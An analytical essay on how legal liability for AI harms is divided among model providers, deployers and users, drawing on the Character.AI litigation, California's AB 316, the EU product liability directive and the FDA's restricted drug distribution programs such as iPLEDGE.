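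Google didn't run the app. Garcia alleged that the founders had developed the chatbot model LaMDA as Google engineers, and that Google had refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. The founders left Google in November 2021 and formed Character Technologies. In 2023 Google supplied the company with cloud services and specialised chips. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that licensed its model to Google, which also rehired the founders.

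Google asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that Garcia hadn't identified any Google component in the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the component-part claim proceed. She wrote that the app's use of technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, would not make Google a supplier. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's chips. Conway found this enough to support the claim that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models. She contrasted it with an earlier case in which designing car seats with the car's maker did not count as substantial participation. The alleged defect in Character.AI was the model's humanlike manner, which led Sewell to read too much into its words.

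Conway also let Garcia proceed with her claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires Google to have actually known of the wrongdoing, and Garcia relied partly on Google's internal research into the dangers of its own models to show that it did. Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, such as its missing age checks, and not for claims about the ideas in its conversations.

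In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle this and several similar suits. The companies didn't disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

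The ruling settles very little. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume the plaintiff's alleged facts are true, and no trial tested Garcia's. Google denied them, telling reporters that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025). Other courts don't have to follow a district judge's ruling. Few providers have so much shared history with a customer, so a company that only rents out a model could argue that its case is different.

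No 2026 ruling seems to have divided responsibility between a model provider and an unrelated deployer. Many of the year's suits concern a company's own chatbot or tests. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* reports that the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March over a person's use of ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards.

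An older case, Mobley v. Workday, does involve two separate companies. Workday sells software that screens job applicants. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday had acted as the agent of an employer that used the software. A supplier can therefore face a claim over its customer's decisions. But Workday sold a finished hiring tool, so its position was closer to the medical software company's than to a model provider's.

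### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

A manufacturer normally has to warn the people who use its product about its dangers. Most US states let the maker of a prescription drug meet this duty by adequately warning the doctor, the "learned intermediary" who understands the drug, knows the patient and decides whether to prescribe. If the doctor ignores a label's warning of kidney damage, the patient's claim is against the doctor. The rule doesn't protect a maker whose warning was inadequate or whose drug was defective. Some courts also make exceptions where no doctor judges the individual case, as in mass vaccination.

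A model provider might argue that it did the same by telling the software company that its model sometimes omits allergies. This argument is weak, because the software company has technical expertise but doesn't know the patient and has no professional duty to act in the patient's interest. The doctor has both the knowledge and the duty, but has probably never seen the provider's documentation. The provider would have a better argument if its warning appeared in the product.

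The software company fits the rule better because it can warn the doctor directly. But a doctor uses a summariser to avoid rereading the whole chart. A doctor who followed a warning to check every summary against the chart would lose most of that benefit, so a court might reasonably doubt that the warning was adequate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related complaint that current law exposes the person who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of the layer that caused the error.

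An app for the general public has no intermediary. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and the district court let her failure-to-warn claim proceed.

### Blaming the AI

A company could also argue that the AI acted on its own. Air Canada made a version of this argument in 2024, when it told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. As Blycha and colleagues note, the tribunal rejected it.

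California's AB 316 bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from using the defence that it autonomously caused the harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). That covers the model provider, a downstream modifier, the software company and the clinic. The governor signed the bill in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), and the law has applied since January 1, 2026.

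AB 316 stops the provider and the software company from blaming the model, but it doesn't make any defendant liable. The patient still has to prove the claim, and each defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that another company was more at fault.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will give injured people a clearer path to compensation. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. The original text said December 9, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the date one day earlier.

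Unlike the AI Act, the directive works through national laws, and some countries are late in passing theirs. Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* on December 4 that Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament. People generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian patient might have to wait for the national law.

The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't careless, and it counts software as a product. Its introduction says that the law should treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. A component can be intangible, so a model that a product reaches through an API probably counts as one. In the allergy case, the rules would work like this:

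- The software company is liable if its summariser is defective, even if the model caused the defect.
- The model provider is also liable if its model was defective and made the summariser defective.
- The provider escapes if it proves that the defect came from the summariser's design, or from instructions the software company gave it.
- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, then puts it on the market, becomes liable as a manufacturer. It escapes if it proves that the defect was in a part its changes didn't affect.

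The provider would probably argue that a summariser without an allergy check has a design fault. Once the patient has shown that the model was defective and caused the harm, the provider has to prove this defence.

The directive also makes it easier for patients to prove their case. If a patient shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that one is likely. These presumptions, which the company can rebut, could matter when a zero-retention contract has left the provider with no record of the prompt.

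The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan's AI agent, whose losses the bank leaves with its customers. A job applicant rejected by a faulty screener couldn't claim lost wages under the directive either. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, though a company that builds a commercial product on such software is still liable for the product.

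The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### When the deployer can't pay

Suppose a US court finds that the patient suffered $10 million of harm. It puts 30% of the fault on the provider and 70% on the software company, which has only $1 million. (These numbers are illustrative.)

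| Rule | Software company pays | Provider pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $1 million | $9 million | $10 million |
| Several-only liability | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million |

Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole sum from either company. The provider could then try to recover the extra $6 million from the software company, which has nothing left. Under several-only liability, each company owes only its own share, so the patient bears the $6 million shortfall.

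Some states impose joint liability only on defendants whose fault reaches a threshold. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, used 51% in one of its scenarios. Under that threshold, the provider in the example would pay $5 million if it were 50% at fault and $9 million if it were 51% at fault. Colorado's 2026 law allocates relative fault between developers and deployers, but only in discrimination suits over certain automated decisions.

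The EU directive applies joint and several liability only among companies that are liable in the first place. If the provider proved that the software company's design caused the defect, the provider would owe nothing, and the patient would get $1 million.

Joint and several liability gives providers a reason to check that a customer is careful and insured before letting it build a medical product, though it seems harsh on a provider that was mostly not at fault and might lead providers to turn away small customers. Under several-only liability, a software company with $1 million has little financial reason to prevent a $10 million accident, and the provider has little reason to worry about that.

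Both rules become harder to apply as more companies join the chain. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes one company supplying data, a second training the model, a third modifying it and a fourth deploying it, and notes that it is hard to prove each one's contribution. It suggests borrowing from US toxic waste cleanup law, so that each contributor is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. That seems fairer than making the patient prove each company's share, since the companies have the test results and logs.

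### Contracts and insurance

The provider and the software company can agree beforehand who will bear a loss. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims. A liability cap limits how much one side can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year. In a disclaimer, the provider states that it doesn't promise accurate output or fitness for a purpose such as medicine.

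Suppose the software company has plenty of money and pays the patient the full $10 million. It could normally recover $3 million from the provider, but if the contract caps the provider's liability at $200,000, the software company bears $9.8 million. If it has also agreed to indemnify the provider against patients' claims, it probably bears the full $10 million.

These terms don't bind the patient, who never signed the contract. In the EU, companies can't limit their liability to injured people by contract, so Product Law Perspective (2026) advises them to review their supplier contracts and insurance. If the software company has only $1 million, its indemnity is nearly worthless, and the provider still pays $9 million under joint and several liability. The directive lets a small maker of software components agree with its customer that the customer won't seek repayment from it. A large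 model provider doesn't qualify for this rule, so the validity of a similar term in its contract depends on national law.

Insurance can matter more than the contract. With a $5 million policy, the software company could pay $6 million in total. Under joint and several liability, the provider would then pay $4 million instead of $9 million. Under several-only liability, the patient would receive $9 million instead of $4 million.

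In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude harm arising from generative AI. If the software company's insurer had used such a clause, the $5 million might not be available, and the provider or the patient would bear the loss. A provider could sensibly ask to see medical customers' insurance policies before accepting them.

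### Liability and the search for faults

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but it can also discourage them from looking for it. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the threat of lawsuits gives leading AI developers a reason not to investigate and disclose new risks. In the Garcia case, for example, Google's internal research helped support the claim that it knew of the danger. Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, adds that a developer's tests and safety evaluations can show that it should have foreseen a harm. If a provider records how often its model omits allergies, the records help its customers, but a patient's lawyer could also use them as evidence.

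Ramakrishnan would still base liability mainly on negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care, because negligence law can consider a risky technology's benefits to others. Law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, similarly argues that liability without fault could discourage AI systems that do more good than harm. Negligence is harder for the patient to prove, so Ramakrishnan proposes an exception for when a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety or acts much as a criminal would. A jury could then hear the case without further evidence of carelessness.

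In principle, a company that deliberately avoids testing can also be negligent, but an outsider would struggle to show what the tests would have found. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulation before harm occurs that empowers government bodies or neutral experts to ensure that developers properly investigate and reduce the risks.

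## How restricted drug distribution divides duties

Ramakrishnan wants AI regulation to act before harm occurs, as drug regulation routinely does. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a drug may go on sale, and for some dangerous drugs it also sets conditions on who may prescribe, sell and take them.

Thalidomide is the classic case of restricted distribution. Companies sold it as a sedative in many countries from the late 1950s, though the FDA kept it off the US market, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Doctors later found that it worked well against a painful skin complication of leprosy. A permanent ban would have denied it to patients who could not become pregnant, while ordinary sale would eventually have injured more babies. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide on condition that its manufacturer, Celgene, register doctors, pharmacies and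 patients, and that women who could become pregnant take regular pregnancy tests.

Manufacturers set up other early programs voluntarily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2017). The makers of isotretinoin, an acne drug that also causes birth defects, ran separate safety programs in 2002 and 2003. In February 2004 the FDA's advisory committees recommended that all the makers join a single program that would register every patient, doctor and pharmacy and tie pregnancy tests more closely to dispensing. That program, iPLEDGE, began in 2005.

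In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require such a program, called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). The manufacturer that holds the drug's FDA approval, called the sponsor, has to run it. In the National Academies' *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* (2024), the lawyer Lynn Mehler describes drugs that need a REMS as a middle category. The FDA can approve some drugs without a REMS because their benefits clearly outweigh their risks, and it can't approve others at all. A REMS is for drugs whose benefits outweigh their risks only if people use them under certain conditions.

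### The legal test and the six safe-use elements

Under the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, the FDA can require a REMS only if it decides one is necessary for the drug's benefits to outweigh its risks. It must consider how many people are likely to take the drug and for how long, how ill they are, how much the drug is expected to help them, and how serious its side effects are.

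A mild REMS may require little more than a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. The strictest conditions are the safe-use elements, which the law calls "elements to assure safe use". They have to pass a harder test:

- The drug works, but the FDA couldn't approve it, or would withdraw it, without them.
- They address a specific serious risk listed on the drug's label, and are in proportion to that risk.
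- Given the risk, they don't unduly burden patients' access to the drug. The FDA has to consider people with life-threatening illnesses and people in rural areas in particular.
- As far as practicable, they fit the systems that pharmacies and wholesalers already use, and match the conditions on other drugs with similar risks.

The FDA must also publicly explain, within 30 days of imposing the elements, how they will reduce the risk. The law lists six elements, and a REMS can combine them. Some of the examples below come from the FDA's *Roles of Different Participants in REMS* and from Toyserkani, Huynh and Morrato (2020), in *Adaptation for Regulatory Application*.

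| Safe-use element | Example |
|---|---|
| Prescribers need training, experience or certification | Only enrolled doctors can prescribe isotretinoin |
| Pharmacies or clinics that dispense the drug need certification | Only enrolled pharmacies can dispense isotretinoin |
| Patients can get the drug only in certain settings | Hospitals and infusion centres give Lemtrada, for multiple sclerosis, because the infusion can cause life-threatening reactions |
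| Patients need proof of safe conditions before they get the drug | A negative pregnancy test before isotretinoin |
| Each patient has monitoring | Staff watch for delirium and heavy sedation after an injection of Zyprexa Relprevv |
| Each patient joins a registry | The registry may record whether a particular side effect occurs |

By September 2019 the FDA had approved 284 of these programs, and 61 were active. Toyserkani and colleagues found that 51 of the active programs included safe-use elements. The FDA had stopped requiring most of the programs that only provided information.

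### One isotretinoin prescription

Suppose a 20-year-old woman has severe acne that antibiotics haven't cleared, and her doctor suggests isotretinoin.

The capsules reach her pharmacy through a registered wholesaler. Under terms the FDA published for the start of iPLEDGE, a wholesaler had to register each distribution centre every year and could ship only to pharmacies or other wholesalers in the program. A wholesaler that broke the terms could lose its registration after an investigation, and the manufacturers would then stop supplying it.

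Her doctor must also be in the program. According to iPLEDGE REMS's *Prescriber Guide* (2026), doctors enrol, accept an agreement and renew their status every year. The doctor explains the risk of birth defects, confirms a negative pregnancy test done in a medical setting, and registers her. She then uses two forms of contraception, or commits to abstinence, for a month before she can start treatment. If her periods are regular, she has a second pregnancy test in the first five days of her next period.

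The doctor enters the patient's negative pregnancy test result and contraception into the iPLEDGE website. The patient logs in separately, answers questions about preventing pregnancy, and enters her contraception herself. According to iPLEDGE REMS's *Pharmacist Guide* (2023), the main method she reports has to match the one her doctor reported.

At the pharmacy, the pharmacist uses the website or phone line to request permission to dispense. If every entry is in order, the system returns an authorisation number and a "Do Not Dispense To Patient After" date. The pharmacist doesn't have to interpret the patient's pregnancy test or judge whether her contraception is adequate.

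The patient has seven days to collect the capsules, counting the day she gives the sample. If that was a Monday, the pharmacy can dispense until the end of Sunday. After that, the pharmacist has to reverse the authorisation and put the capsules back in stock, and the patient needs another test.

She gets at most a 30-day supply and no refills, so the testing, questions and authorisation repeat every month. She has another test on the day of her last dose and a final one 30 days later. A five-month course with no missed windows therefore requires eight pregnancy tests. A patient who can't get pregnant needs no pregnancy tests, but still has to enrol and hear about the risks.

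The FDA approved looser rules in February 2026, to take effect in August. According to the FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, doctors can now let patients test at home during and after treatment, though not before it. A patient who misses her first seven-day window can also repeat the test immediately, instead of waiting out the previously required "19-day lockout".

### Who is legally bound

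Everyone in that chain has tasks, but the REMS law puts the legal duty on the sponsor. According to Mehler, the sponsor must make sure that prescribers, pharmacies and patients comply, even if it pays another company to run the program. If the sponsor fails, the FDA can treat the drug as misbranded, which exposes the sponsor to fines, loss of approval or criminal liability.

*iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* (2023), a briefing paper from the Isotretinoin Products Manufacturers Group (IPMG), also accepts that sponsors must ensure that doctors, patients, pharmacies and wholesalers comply. The statute's wording on supervision is milder. It allows a REMS to include a system through which the sponsor can take "reasonable steps" to monitor and work to improve how pharmacies and others carry out their tasks.

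The sponsors' power over doctors and pharmacies comes from the terms of enrolment. Pharmacies agree to be audited by the sponsors or a company acting for them, to buy isotretinoin only from registered wholesalers, and never to pass it to another pharmacy. The sponsors also investigate how doctors classify patients, and can ask for medical records. A doctor who deliberately records a fertile woman as unable to get pregnant can permanently lose the ability to prescribe isotretinoin. Under the 2023 guide, a pharmacy that dispensed the drug without an authorisation could be suspended for 90 days.

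The isotretinoin sponsors require every prescriber to enrol with them directly, so they can exclude one careless doctor without affecting other prescribers. Anthropic cannot directly exclude a doctor who approves AI-suggested doses without reading them, because the doctor's account is with the software company or the hospital.

A sponsor earns money from each prescription, though, so it has a reason to be lenient. Mehler describes excluding a doctor or pharmacy as a "last resort". But the threat of losing approval for the whole drug gives the sponsor a reason to be strict.

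The FDA can also be slow to change a program that somebody else runs. In December 2021 the manufacturers moved iPLEDGE to a new platform, and many users couldn't log in. The FDA proposed two temporary fixes, but the manufacturers said they couldn't implement them quickly and instead built a tool that let doctors email login links to patients. A month after the move, the FDA said a lot of work remained. In November 2023 it told the manufacturers to loosen the testing rules, and it approved the changes more than two years later. In the meantime it announced that it wouldn't object if doctors followed some of the looser rules.

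The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which controls opioids and other drugs prone to abuse, uses a different system. Mehler explains that the DEA registers the businesses and locations that physically handle the drugs, so wholesalers and pharmacies are directly accountable to it. A sponsor that outsources all the physical work doesn't need to register. Opioids are subject to both systems.

The EU's AI Act is closer to the DEA's approach, since it gives model providers, builders and deployers their own legal duties. Anthropic's usage policy resembles a REMS because one company sets conditions for everyone below it. But no regulator has approved those conditions or checks whether Anthropic enforces them.

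### One program for competing manufacturers

iPLEDGE covers every isotretinoin product that the FDA has approved. A doctor enrols once and a pharmacist checks one system, whichever company made the capsules. A shared program also removes an obvious loophole. If each manufacturer ran its own, a doctor excluded from one could prescribe a rival's version, and manufacturers might compete by making their checks easier.

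Sharing a safety program gives the original manufacturer a chance to obstruct its rivals. A company that wants to sell a generic has to join the program or build another one, and it needs samples of the original drug for testing. The original manufacturer could refuse to cooperate and blame the safety rules. The U.S. Code forbids sponsors from using safe-use elements to block or delay a generic, and since 2019 it has specified that supplying samples to eligible developers doesn't violate a REMS.

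Congress also loosened the sharing rule in 2019. Generic manufacturers previously had to share the original drug's safety program unless the FDA granted a waiver. They can now choose a separate program that works differently but achieves the same level of safety. The FDA can still impose a single program if no separate one would meet that standard, and it can require that a separate program be open to other generic versions.

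AI safety rules can have similar side effects. Anthropic blocks attempts to copy its models and some requests about developing advanced AI, which limits misuse but can also hinder competitors. Independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 at launch because its filters blocked some of their prompts. A law that let providers restrict access for safety reasons would need a rule like the one on drug samples, so that qualified testers could still get access.

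### The closest AI counterparts

| Drug distribution | Closest AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Model provider | The law makes the sponsor answer for the people downstream. A model provider mostly decides for itself how far to supervise them. |
| Certified pharmacy | Cloud host or deployer | The pharmacy needs a new authorisation for each isotretinoin prescription. A host or deployer usually has continuing access. |
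| Certified prescriber | Professional user, such as a doctor or security tester | The prescriber enrols in the sponsor's program. The provider may not know that the professional user exists. |
| Patient registry | Usage log | The registry holds a few facts about people it can identify. The log holds large amounts of text, often without names. |
| Negative pregnancy test | Proof that a use is legitimate, such as a network owner's consent | A laboratory can check for pregnancy. The provider usually has to take the customer's word. |

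Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is probably the closest thing AI has to a REMS, but it approves security firms rather than each attack they test. A program modelled on iPLEDGE would require the network's owner to log in separately and confirm the target and dates before the model would help. The owner's answers would have to match the security firm's, as a patient's answer must match her doctor's in iPLEDGE.

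This arrangement would also protect privacy better than handing over logs. The pharmacist gets an authorisation number rather than the patient's medical file, and a provider could likewise get confirmation of a test without seeing the contract behind it.

The REMS test would also have helped in June 2026, when US officials worried about a way around Claude Fable 5's hacking filter. They had no established option between leaving the model on sale and forcing it off the market. A REMS-style law would have required them to name a specific serious risk and choose conditions in proportion to it. A bar on foreign nationals would probably have failed that test.

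### Where the comparison fails

A safe-use element has to address a specific serious risk that the label already lists. iPLEDGE controls access to isotretinoin on the basis of only one of the drug's risks, for which there is a cheap and reliable test. Isotretinoin may also cause depression and suicidal thoughts, and the iPLEDGE REMS guide explains what doctors should tell patients about this, but the pharmacy's authorisation doesn't depend on any check for depression.

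A general-purpose model has dozens of risks, and people discover some of them only after release. No test shows whether a user will misuse it. A program as specific as iPLEDGE might work for one capability, such as writing software exploits, but it could hardly work for everything a model can do.

Isotretinoin patients also have good reason to cooperate, since almost none of them want a child with birth defects. The program can therefore prevent much of the harm by informing and reminding them. Some may still cheat, and the FDA requires doctors who allow home tests to guard against falsified results. By contrast, someone who uses a model to attack a hospital wants to cause harm and will lie to get past each check.

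The REMS law covers deliberate misuse, because it counts harm from abuse and intentional overdose among a drug's adverse effects. But the program for opioid painkillers, where abuse is the central problem, mainly requires manufacturers to make training available to health workers. Keeping opioids away from abusers depends in large part on the DEA's rules for companies that handle the drugs.

Drugs are also physical and run out, whereas anyone who downloads a model can keep using it indefinitely and copy it for a thousand other people in an afternoon. A patient who has swallowed her 30 capsules has to pass the checks again to get more, and a pharmacy that leaves the program has to return its unused stock.

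Doctors and pharmacists have professional licences that took years to earn and that they could lose. The founder of a small software company usually has nothing similar at stake and can start again under another name. Some users are AI agents, which could easily pass iPLEDGE's comprehension questions but couldn't be held responsible for their answers. If one hospital employee sets up an agent that sends 10,000 requests overnight, a similar program for AI would have to certify the employee, the agent or the hospital, and drug law offers little guidance on which.

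Finally, drugs change more slowly than AI models. The FDA could take over two years to amend iPLEDGE because isotretinoin in 2026 is the same molecule as it was in 2005. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and rewrote its biology filter in August. If a regulator had to approve every such change in advance, customers would often have replaced the model before the approval came.

### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

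Earlier proposals have mostly borrowed the FDA's power to approve products before sale. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the British research group the Ada Lovelace Institute, is the best developed. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. It compares foundation models with the riskiest class of medical devices and software, and concludes that the models are at least as complex and more novel.

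The institute recommends that developers have to prove their most capable models safe and get regulators' approval before releasing them. Developers would be responsible for dangers that are the same in every setting, while each industry's regulators would deal with those that depend on the use. The proposal borrows an FDA rule under which ready-made software in critical equipment needs further approval unless the FDA has already approved it for that setting. So an energy company could build on an approved model, but it would still need its own regulator's permission to use the model to run part of the power grid.

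The Ada Lovelace Institute also explains why the approach might not transfer. The FDA can regulate even widely used products because experts agree on how they cause harm, and the harm starts when a company distributes them to consumers. Neither is true of foundation models. In the institute's example, a criminal uses GPT-4 to write phishing software. The danger might have arisen in training, when the model learned to program, or at release, when the developer let it answer such requests. It might then have spread through a chatbot, an API, a leak or someone else's app. A regulator that controls one of those points can miss the others, and a model that has already spread may be impossible to recall. The institute therefore wants checks throughout the supply chain, with early approvals used partly to help regulators learn what to look for.

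It also warns that a clinical trial in several stages can cost tens of millions of dollars, which only large companies can afford, and that similar demands on AI developers could entrench the biggest ones. The FDA sometimes depends on industry for expertise, and AI companies hold an even larger share of the knowledge in their field. These are serious objections to requiring approval for every model, but weaker objections to restricting a single dangerous capability, which would affect far fewer companies.

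Williams and colleagues used drug regulation to consider the narrower problem of companies that modify someone else's model. A generic manufacturer has to show that its drug is equivalent to the original. Similarly, a company that modifies a model might have to show that its version still meets the original's safety benchmarks. In the EU and the UK, manufacturers can make small changes to an approved drug by notifying the regulator, but need permission for changes that could affect safety. Williams and colleagues suggest that the same kind of split could work if AI models needed approval. The split would be harder to apply to AI because a change that looks small can affect safety without the company noticing.

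They also describe an EU rule that is closer to restricted distribution. Sellers of certain chemicals that people could use to make bombs must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose, obtain documents such as a licence, and report suspicious purchases. Unlike a REMS, the rule doesn't depend on a doctor or on the seller knowing the buyer's medical condition. It also assumes that some buyers intend harm, so it is a better guide to cyberattacks than iPLEDGE.

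### Where a hosted model is easier to control

A model that stays on the provider's or a cloud host's servers is in some ways easier to control than a drug, because the provider or host can refuse the next request, while a drug's sponsor can't take back capsules that a patient has at home. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that when customers reach a model through an API, the provider keeps so much control that it can usually correct a problem after release. The institute wants providers and hosts to have a legal duty to restrict, suspend or retire harmful models. Hosts would also have to alert regulators to dangerous models that they couldn't remove themselves.

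Control over a hosted model can also be much more precise. Anthropic can give one security firm access to exploit writing and withhold it from another, or take it away from a customer that has too many users. OpenAI can block one user of an app without blocking the others. Software can check access on every request at little cost, while iPLEDGE takes a pharmacist's time for each monthly supply.

A model provider can control access precisely, but only to its own systems. A doctor excluded from iPLEDGE loses access to every manufacturer's isotretinoin, but a customer whom Anthropic excludes can apply to OpenAI the same day, or download an open-weight model and use it without any provider's oversight.

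## Evidence on the effects and burdens of restricted drug programs

The United States has restricted the distribution of some drugs for decades, but there is little good evidence of how much harm the restrictions prevent. The FDA often requires a program as a condition of approval, so there was never a time when Americans could take the drug without it. If a new drug damages the liver of 3 in every 1,000 patients who take it under a REMS, the figure without the program might have been 13 or still 3, and no one can tell which from the program's records.

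Researchers therefore have to find a comparison elsewhere. They can compare a program with the weaker one it replaced, with the rules in another country, or with what happens after the program ends.

### What the official reviews found

Manufacturers have to send the FDA regular assessments of their programs. *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, examined the latest assessment for each of 49 programs and the FDA's response to it.

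| FDA's conclusion | All 49 programs | The 19 with safe-use elements |
|---|---|---|
| Met all its goals | 7 | 1 |
| Didn't meet all its goals | 21 | 8 |
| The FDA couldn't tell | 17 | 8 |
| The FDA didn't give a conclusion | 4 | 2 |

Only one of the 19 programs was counted as a success, but the other 18 may still have prevented harm. When the FDA found that a program had missed a goal, the reason was usually that patients or doctors didn't know enough about the drug's risks. Patients who do badly on a survey about those risks can still be safe if their doctor orders the right blood test.

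The missing data is a bigger problem. Manufacturers left out information the FDA had requested in 23 of the 49 assessments. One manufacturer didn't report how many pharmacies it had excluded for breaking the rules. The FDA had no power to punish companies for leaving out information. It could act against the ten companies that sent their assessments late, but it hadn't done so. The law also required the FDA to evaluate the safe-use elements of at least one drug every year, but by the end of 2011 it had done this only once, for isotretinoin, and nobody had baseline data from before that drug's program.

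In 2019 the FDA published draft guidance on how manufacturers should plan their assessments. *Pragmatic applications of implementation science frameworks to regulatory science* (Huynh, Toyserkani and Morrato, 2021) examined the 674 measures in the assessment plans of 23 programs that the FDA approved from 2014 to 2018. Most measures concerned how a program was running, such as how many pharmacies had enrolled. Fewer concerned patients' health, and none tested the assumptions behind a program's design. In 2024 the FDA issued draft guidance to address this with a "logic model", which connects each requirement to the behaviour it should change and the harm it should prevent.

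AI companies' access programs could easily repeat the mistake. Anthropic can count the security firms it has approved, but that count doesn't measure how many attacks its checks prevented. A regulator that wants to know whether a new rule works should start collecting data on misuse before the rule takes effect.

### Training doctors

The program for long-acting opioid painkillers, which began in 2012, relied mainly on voluntary training. Manufacturers paid for courses, and the FDA set targets for how many prescribers should take them. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020) reports that the companies never reached half of any target. Four years after the courses began, the companies had trained 88,316 prescribers, and the target was 192,000.

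The companies reported that opioid prescribing and its harms had fallen. But the FDA found that both had started falling before the program began, so it couldn't attribute the declines to the training. In 2018 the FDA replaced the program's goal of reducing harm with the goal of educating health workers. The new goal is easier to measure, but a program could meet it without preventing any overdoses.

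Most of the FDA's outside advisers wanted to make the training compulsory. The FDA refused because it would have had to build a restrictive enrolment system for a very large number of prescribers, which might have made it harder for patients to get pain relief.

Compulsory training has a mixed record too. In *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* (2023), Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues interviewed 31 doctors who prescribed four other restricted drugs. Most thought the programs had little effect on their practice, because they already knew the risks and would have ordered the tests anyway. But 28 of the 31 worked at academic medical centres. Several of them thought the programs did more for doctors who rarely see the disease, which interviews mostly with specialists can't test.

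### Fast-acting fentanyl

Some fentanyl products, such as lozenges and nasal sprays, work within minutes and are 50 to 100 times as strong as morphine. The FDA approved them for sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who are opioid-tolerant, meaning their bodies have adapted to taking opioids every day. In people without this tolerance, the drug can fatally slow breathing.

The program for transmucosal immediate-release fentanyl (TIRF) drugs dates from 2011 and was much stricter than the program for long-acting opioids. Doctors and pharmacists had to train and enrol every two years, only certified pharmacies could dispense the drugs, and patients had to sign a form about the risks. But doctors didn't have to document that a patient was opioid-tolerant. The Inspector General's 2020 review describes what the FDA learned from the manufacturers' reports and how it responded.

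| Manufacturers' report | Main finding | FDA's response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Only 59% of surveyed prescribers and 47% of pharmacists knew what the FDA had approved the drugs for | Asked for better data and more survey questions |
| December 2014 | Side-effect reports didn't record whether patients were opioid-tolerant | Told the companies how to analyse tolerance |
| December 2015 | 42% of patients weren't opioid-tolerant when they first got the drug | Called the finding concerning and asked for more analysis |
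| December 2016 | 35% to 55% of patients weren't opioid-tolerant | Concluded that the program had missed its main goal, asked for more analysis, and held a public meeting in August 2018 |

In March 2019, more than three years after the companies reported the 42% figure, the FDA announced that doctors would have to document opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription. It also required a registry of outpatients. The revised program was still under FDA review when the Inspector General reported in September 2020.

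The FDA understandably wanted solid data before it changed the program, because a hasty restriction could have left dying cancer patients in pain. But each request for better data took about a year to answer, while patients kept getting a drug that could kill them. It would have been better to decide in advance what result would trigger a change. For example, the FDA could have announced in 2011 that it would require proof of tolerance if more than 10% of patients were not tolerant.

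The program may still have done some good. In *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl*, Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019) studied Medicare patients from 2010 to 2014 and found a sustained fall in the share of prescriptions that went to people without known opioid tolerance. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a share can fall and still be far too high. However, the FDA's own analysis found that abuse of these drugs, relative to the number of prescriptions, rose after the program began.

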